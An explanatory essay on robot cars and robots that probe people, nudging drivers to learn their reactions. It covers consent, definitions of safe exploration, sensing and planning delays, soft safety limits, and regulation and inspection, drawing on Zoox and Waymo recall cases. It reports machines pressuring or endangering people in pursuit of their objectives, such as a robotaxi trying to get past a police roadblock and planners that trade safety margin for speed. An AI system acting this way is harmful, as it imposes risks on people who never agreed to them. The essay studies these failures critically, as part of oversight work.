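The researchers who measured pain took care to protect their participants. An ethics committee approved Han and colleagues' study, and every participant gave written consent. Behrens and colleagues also had ethical approval, insured their participants against injury and told them to stop each test as soon as it began to hurt. A driver nudged by a robot car has none of these protections, although the nudge could injure her far more seriously.

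One answer is that drivers already accept nudges from one another as part of using the road. This is reasonable if the robot car probes only to complete the merge and is no more dangerous than a careful human driver. It is less convincing if the company keeps the other driver's reaction to train later cars, because she then bears a risk for the company's research and is more like a volunteer in a laboratory.

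Asking each driver on a motorway for consent is impractical. A company could put a sign on the car or seek approval from a regulator on the public's behalf, but neither gives an individual driver a way to refuse. A sign could also change what the probe measures, as the onboard operator did in Soni and Fox's study.

### Two meanings of "safe exploration"

Researchers also disagree about what safe exploration means. Machine-learning researchers usually take an engineer's view, in which the agent should cause no accidents while it learns. The engineer decides what counts as an accident and can use knowledge that the agent lacks, for example by adding a safety filter.

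Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, object that this leaves out the agent's point of view. For the agent, a mistake is an outcome it didn't intend or wouldn't endorse afterwards. On this view, an agent explores safely if it understands the risks it takes and takes only those it considers worthwhile. But an agent can avoid such mistakes and still be dangerous. A merging car rewarded only for speed crashes once in 333 merges without making a mistake by its own standard.

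The two views can disagree about the same probe. The merging car that underestimated the risk of nudging distracted drivers believed each nudge was safe, but an engineer counting crashes would eventually find otherwise. Conversely, a car that knowingly takes an unacceptable risk may get through a short test without a crash and so appear safe.

An engineer's definition therefore requires a probe to avoid every harm on the list, whatever the robot believes, so it fails if the list or the measures are inadequate. A definition based on the agent's knowledge requires the robot to estimate the danger accurately before it probes. This second definition protects the other driver only if the robot's objective gives weight to her injuries.

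A third proposal classifies exploration by when the information is used. An agent may explore to do better in the current encounter, or its training method may make it explore so that it does better in later ones. The proposal uses "safe exploration" only for making the second kind less harmful. This would exclude most of the probes that engineers have built, because they serve the current encounter. For example, a car that nudges a driver to find out whether she is attentive uses the answer within seconds. The same nudge would count if the company used her reaction to train its next car.

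## Whether limits on probing hold on real machines

Suppose a robot car's designers have agreed on a definition of a safe probe and written it into the car as a limit. The car still has to know where people are, work out whether a nudge would break the limit, and retreat in time if something goes wrong. In the merging example, a car with another driver approaching at 8 metres per second needed a gap of 22 metres, which allowed for a 2-second retreat and a driver who might accelerate. That figure assumed perfect sensors and instant calculation. If the car's estimate of the gap can be wrong by $e$ metres, and $\tau$ seconds pass before it starts to retreat, the gap must be at least

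$$e + v(T + \tau) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(T + \tau)^2$$

An error of 1 metre and a delay of half a second raise the required distance from 22 metres to about 30. A filter that still enforces 22 metres would allow nudges that the car can't safely abandon.

### People the sensors lose

Lee, Kim and colleagues built a system for robot arms that work near people (*Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, 2025). A neural network uses one depth camera to estimate which parts of the workspace are occupied, including parts hidden behind the arm. It also scores the risk of a future collision from 0 to 1. When the score passes 0.8, the arm switches to a policy trained to avoid obstacles. Each update takes about 6 milliseconds.

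They tested several systems in simulation, with an obstacle moving into the arm's path. For four of these systems, the table gives the share of 50 trials that ended in a collision. A potential field is a simple control method that steers the arm as if obstacles repelled it.

| What the robot knew about the obstacle | Control method | Obstacle at 0.2 m/s | Obstacle at 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position and shape | Potential field | 2% | 18% |
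| Estimate from a learned distance model | Potential field | 8% | 38% |
| Outline drawn around the visible points | Potential field | 78% | 82% |
| Lee and colleagues' occupancy estimate | Trained policy | 6% | 36% |

The first three rows share a control method, so comparing them shows how much sensing matters. The outline method did worst because the camera captured only part of the obstacle and the robot underestimated its size. But even a robot with perfect information hit the faster obstacle in nearly one trial in five, and people usually walk about three times as fast as that obstacle moved. Unlike these obstacles, an attentive worker would try to get out of the way, but one looking at something else might not.

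A robot can also lose sight of someone because they are close. The robot's arm appears in its camera images, so the software has to remove the arm from them before detecting obstacles. In one system that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, this step sometimes removed nearby obstacles too, and the arm then ran into them.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a similar weakness to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare cases, a car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive on. Zoox considered this highly unlikely at higher speeds. A car that edges forward to test how a pedestrian reacts may well move this slowly, so the gentlest probes could happen at the speeds where the car was most likely to lose track of someone.

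Sensors on the robot's own body avoid some of these blind spots. Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (*Move, Don't Think*, 2026) trained simulated humanoid robots with 64 proximity sensors to dodge balls thrown from 2 to 3 metres away. Robots with wide-view, low-detail sensors learned much faster than robots with narrow, detailed ones. However, the simulated sensors had no noise or delay, because the researchers assumed that engineers would eliminate both. A ball thrown at 5 metres per second travels half a metre in a tenth of a second, so with that much delay, a sensor with a half-metre range would warn the robot only as the ball arrived.

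### Plans that arrive late

Lee and colleagues' simulator paused at every step until the robot had finished calculating. Real traffic doesn't pause, and planners that probe are often slow. Wang and colleagues, who published the November 2026 planner, reported how long five planners took to produce a plan. Each step of their simulation lasted 0.1 seconds.

| Planner | Time per plan, merging | Time per plan, crossing |
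|---|---|---|
| November 2026 planner | 0.32 s | 0.65 s |
| D-MPPI | 0.08 s | 0.26 s |
| RA-MPPI, no probing | 0.54 s | 0.49 s |
| ID-SMPC | 0.82 s | 2.12 s |
| AIG-MPC | 1.24 s | 1.35 s |

D-MPPI was the only planner fast enough to keep up with the simulation, and only when merging. The cars crossing the robot's path drove at up to 8 metres per second. At that top speed, a car travels 5 metres in the time the November planner takes to compute one plan, and 17 metres in the time ID-SMPC takes. Wang and colleagues list faster computation as future work.

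Part of the delay comes from probing. With three people nearby, Hu and Fisac's probing planner took 4.03 seconds per plan, nearly three times as long as a similar planner that didn't allow for what the robot would learn. If a car couldn't retreat until it had finished a new plan, a 4.03-second delay would raise the 22-metre gap to 103 metres.

Faster computers and better software will shorten these times. Designers can also pair a slow planner with a fast safety filter, so that the car can retreat without waiting for a new plan. The limit may then hold, but the planner still chooses its probes using old information. It might start a nudge after the other driver has begun to close the gap, and the filter would have to interrupt it.

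A filter's designers also have to allow for the longest delay, because the average doesn't show the dangerous cases. Lee and colleagues' system usually processed its camera data in about 8 milliseconds but once took 72. A planner they compared it with took 0.47 seconds on average and 1.36 at worst.

### Limits with a price

Some limits can fail even if the machine senses and calculates perfectly, because the designers let the planner break them. Let $h_k$ be the amount by which the car's worst-case clearance exceeds the required margin at step $k$. Wang and colleagues require

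$$h_{k+1} \ge (1 - \kappa)\,h_k - \zeta_k, \qquad \zeta_k \ge 0$$

Without the last term, this is the usual condition for a control barrier function, with $\kappa$ again limiting how fast the margin may shrink. The slack variable $\zeta_k$, which has no upper limit, lets the planner violate the condition in exchange for a penalty. If the penalty is 10 points per metre, a plan that falls half a metre short loses 5 points, and the planner will choose it if the shortfall saves 6 points of time and uncertainty.

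Because this constraint is soft, the planner always has a plan, even when another driver swerves and no plan can keep the full margin. If the penalty for using slack is high enough, the planner will use it only in such emergencies. But the penalty has to exceed the most that the car could ever gain by breaking the limit, so the designer again has to choose how large to make a penalty.

The same condition also controls how quickly the car must recover once it is too close. Wang and colleagues make $\kappa$ small when the car is uncertain about the other driver, so that it approaches her slowly. But when $h_k$ is negative, a small $\kappa$ also lets the car recover slowly. Suppose a car is 1 metre short of its margin and uses no further slack. After ten steps, or one second, it may still be 60 centimetres short if $\kappa$ is 0.05, but at most 3 centimetres short if $\kappa$ is 0.3. The condition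 therefore allows the slowest recovery when the car is most uncertain about the driver. The car is also more likely to be too close then, because its uncertainty widens the margin it needs.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a single proof of safety often fails to cover every stage of a robot's contact with a person, because the equations of motion change abruptly when the robot makes contact, slides or lets go. A small error in position also matters much more after contact. If a stiff robot arm presses 1 centimetre too far into an abdomen with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the force rises by 100 newtons.

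### When the emergency stop does the harm

A filter that works as designed can still hurt someone if its intervention surprises people. The best evidence comes from robotaxis that braked too readily. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed an investigation of 258 vehicles, concluded that hard braking by Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes motorcyclists, and three caused injuries.

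Zoox (2025) described two of the crashes, which happened within five days of each other in April 2024. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car. The car wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit it. Zoox initially argued that neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the crashes were not severe. It later issued a recall for software it had already updated, and NHTSA accepted data showing that the update had solved the problem.

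Neither car is known to have been probing. But a filter that interrupts a nudge may brake in the same way, and probing gives it more occasions to do so. Suppose a fleet makes a million nudges and its filter brakes hard unnecessarily in 1 per cent of them. If another vehicle runs into the car in one in 500 of these stops, the filter causes 20 crashes. It still reduces crashes overall if it prevents 100 others. But the better the planner chooses its nudges, the fewer crashes there are to prevent, and if there are only 10, the filter causes more crashes than it prevents.

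Making the filter check for traffic behind before it brakes helps only if the car has another safe option. A car halfway into a lane, with a driver speeding up alongside and a motorcycle close behind, may have none. A filter that counted rear-end crashes as failures would have blocked the nudge into the lane.

### Robotaxis on public roads

Regulators' files and news reports describe many robotaxis moving where people didn't expect them to, but none of the incidents discussed here is known to have been a probe. The companies also seldom make clear whether the car learned the behaviour or followed rules that engineers wrote.

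The case most relevant to probing is a crash in Las Vegas between an empty Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car whose driver had edged forward. Nobody was hurt. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when the robotaxi was travelling above 40 miles per hour and another vehicle crept out of a driveway and stopped, the robotaxi's software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going. The robotaxi then planned its path around that prediction and couldn't respond in time. The case shows that an overconfident model of other drivers can cause a crash on a real road, although it is unclear from the filing whether the prediction came from a trained model. The affected software had been in use for about eight months before the crash exposed the problem.

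Other Zoox cars sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, as the company acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). These movements would look like a nudge to anyone in the next lane, but Zoox treated them as a defect, so they were unlikely to be deliberate probing.

Some Waymo robotaxis recently kept moving when they should have stopped. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one tried to overtake police officers who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The company recalled 4,488 vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. It reported no collisions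 or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

The roadblock shows how a car can put pressure on people without trying to learn anything from them. The police had to react to the robotaxi, but the available accounts suggest it was only trying to get past slow traffic. A probing car might have made the same movement to find out whether the officers would let it through.

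Tesla has deliberately made some of its driver-assistance software more assertive. An early version could roll through junctions where every driver has to stop, until the company disabled the feature in a 2022 recall. The feature worked only when the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, so there was nobody to probe. In October 2025, Tesla brought back a mode called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its other modes. The human driver selects the mode, and Tesla presents it as a driving style and doesn't mention testing other drivers.

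Recall reports can't show how common probing is. They describe what a car did and the danger this created, but the company doesn't have to disclose what its planner was rewarded for. If a car crossed a lane line to test a driver, the public description might be the same as for a car that crossed it by mistake.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) addresses machines that keep learning. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers robot arms and many mobile robots, but not ordinary road vehicles. Manufacturers must assess the hazards present at sale and those they can foresee from the way a machine's behaviour is meant to change.

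The regulation also limits what learning may change. The manufacturer must set limits on the machine's safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to danger, and this ban explicitly covers the learning phase. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

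For a probing robot, this seems to allow the learner to change while its safety filter stays within fixed limits. A margin that shrinks as the robot grows more confident is a harder case. If the margin can fall from 3 metres to 1.5, the manufacturer would probably have to show that 1.5 metres is safe even when the robot is wrongly confident.

Manufacturers must also take account of the psychological stress that working with a machine may cause, so a robot arm that repeatedly lunges at a worker could break the rules without touching her. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also tell its operators what it is going to do. A robot that announces each probe will startle people less, but it will learn only how they react to announced movements, and they may react differently to unexpected ones.

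When machine learning itself performs a safety function, an outside body has to assess the product before sale. This requirement would probably cover a learned filter, but it might not cover a learned planner behind a conventional filter, even though the planner decides how often the robot probes people.

Rules for cars say less about learning. UN Regulation No. 79, which many countries outside the United States apply to steering systems, does limit how hard an automated lane change may force another driver to brake. It covers driver-assistance systems that a human supervises. If the car drives at $v_R$ and a faster car approaches in the next lane at $v_H$, the gap between them must be at least

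$$0.4\,(v_H - v_R) + \frac{(v_H - v_R)^2}{2 \times 3} + 1 \times v_R$$

when the lane change begins. This gives the approaching driver 0.4 seconds to start braking, assumes that she brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared, and leaves a one-second gap at the end. For speeds of 20 and 28 metres per second, the minimum is 34 metres. The car must also signal beforehand. But the formula assumes that she is paying attention, which is what a nudge is often meant to find out. It also applies to lane changes, so a car that edges towards the line and returns might never trigger it.

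In the United States, the main federal tool is reporting. NHTSA's 2025 crash-reporting order doesn't cover a probe that only makes someone brake hard. It also leaves out some relevant crashes, including one of the four that NHTSA linked to Zoox's braking.

Zoox has additional reporting duties under a federal exemption programme for automated vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how an empty Zoox car drove into a smoke-covered fire scene in June 2026, then braked hard while trying to steer away. The company notified NHTSA five days later, as the programme required. A regulator could set similar conditions requiring companies to report probes that cause hard braking.

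### What an inspector could check

An inspector would first have to find out whether a machine probes. The manufacturer could disclose whether the planner has a reward for information, but some planners, such as Hu and Fisac's, probe without one. A better test is to record what the car does in a simulated encounter, then repeat the encounter with its belief about the driver set to near certainty. If the car nudges only when it is unsure, it is probably nudging to learn. An inspector can't edit the belief of a neural network that stores its memory in thousands of unlabelled numbers, but could let the network watch the driver until it should be nearly certain, and then run the encounter.

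The next step is to check the limits where they are likely to fail. The machine's logs could record the longest delay between sensing and braking, every use of slack, and how often the filter intervened. NHTSA did something similar when it asked Zoox for data on hard braking and analysed the events that passed certain thresholds. For probes, the logs should also record how hard other people braked.

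Test results go out of date as a machine learns. An inspector needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a machine fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000. A fleet that nudges 1,000 drivers a day would take a month to provide them. If its software changes every week, no version reaches 30,000. To count encounters from earlier versions, the inspector would have to assume that each new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is what the test is meant to establish.

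This is a strong reason to keep the safety filter fixed while the rest of the system learns. The inspector can then test the filter once, against the worst actions any learner could propose. Recalls already depend on fixed software versions. Zoox could identify which releases had the driveway problem and replace them within nine days of the crash. If each car kept adjusting its own model of drivers, the company could not identify the faulty versions this way unless the car saved a copy of the model after every change.

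Even a fixed version needs checking after approval. Waymo corrected its software after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, and said that every car had the correction by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* explains that the regulator began to examine the fix in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. Almost a year of driving followed the correction, so the later incidents don't prove that it was useless. To judge whether it worked, an inspector would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the change. An inspector checking a probing car would likewise need a record of every probe, including those that ended without incident.
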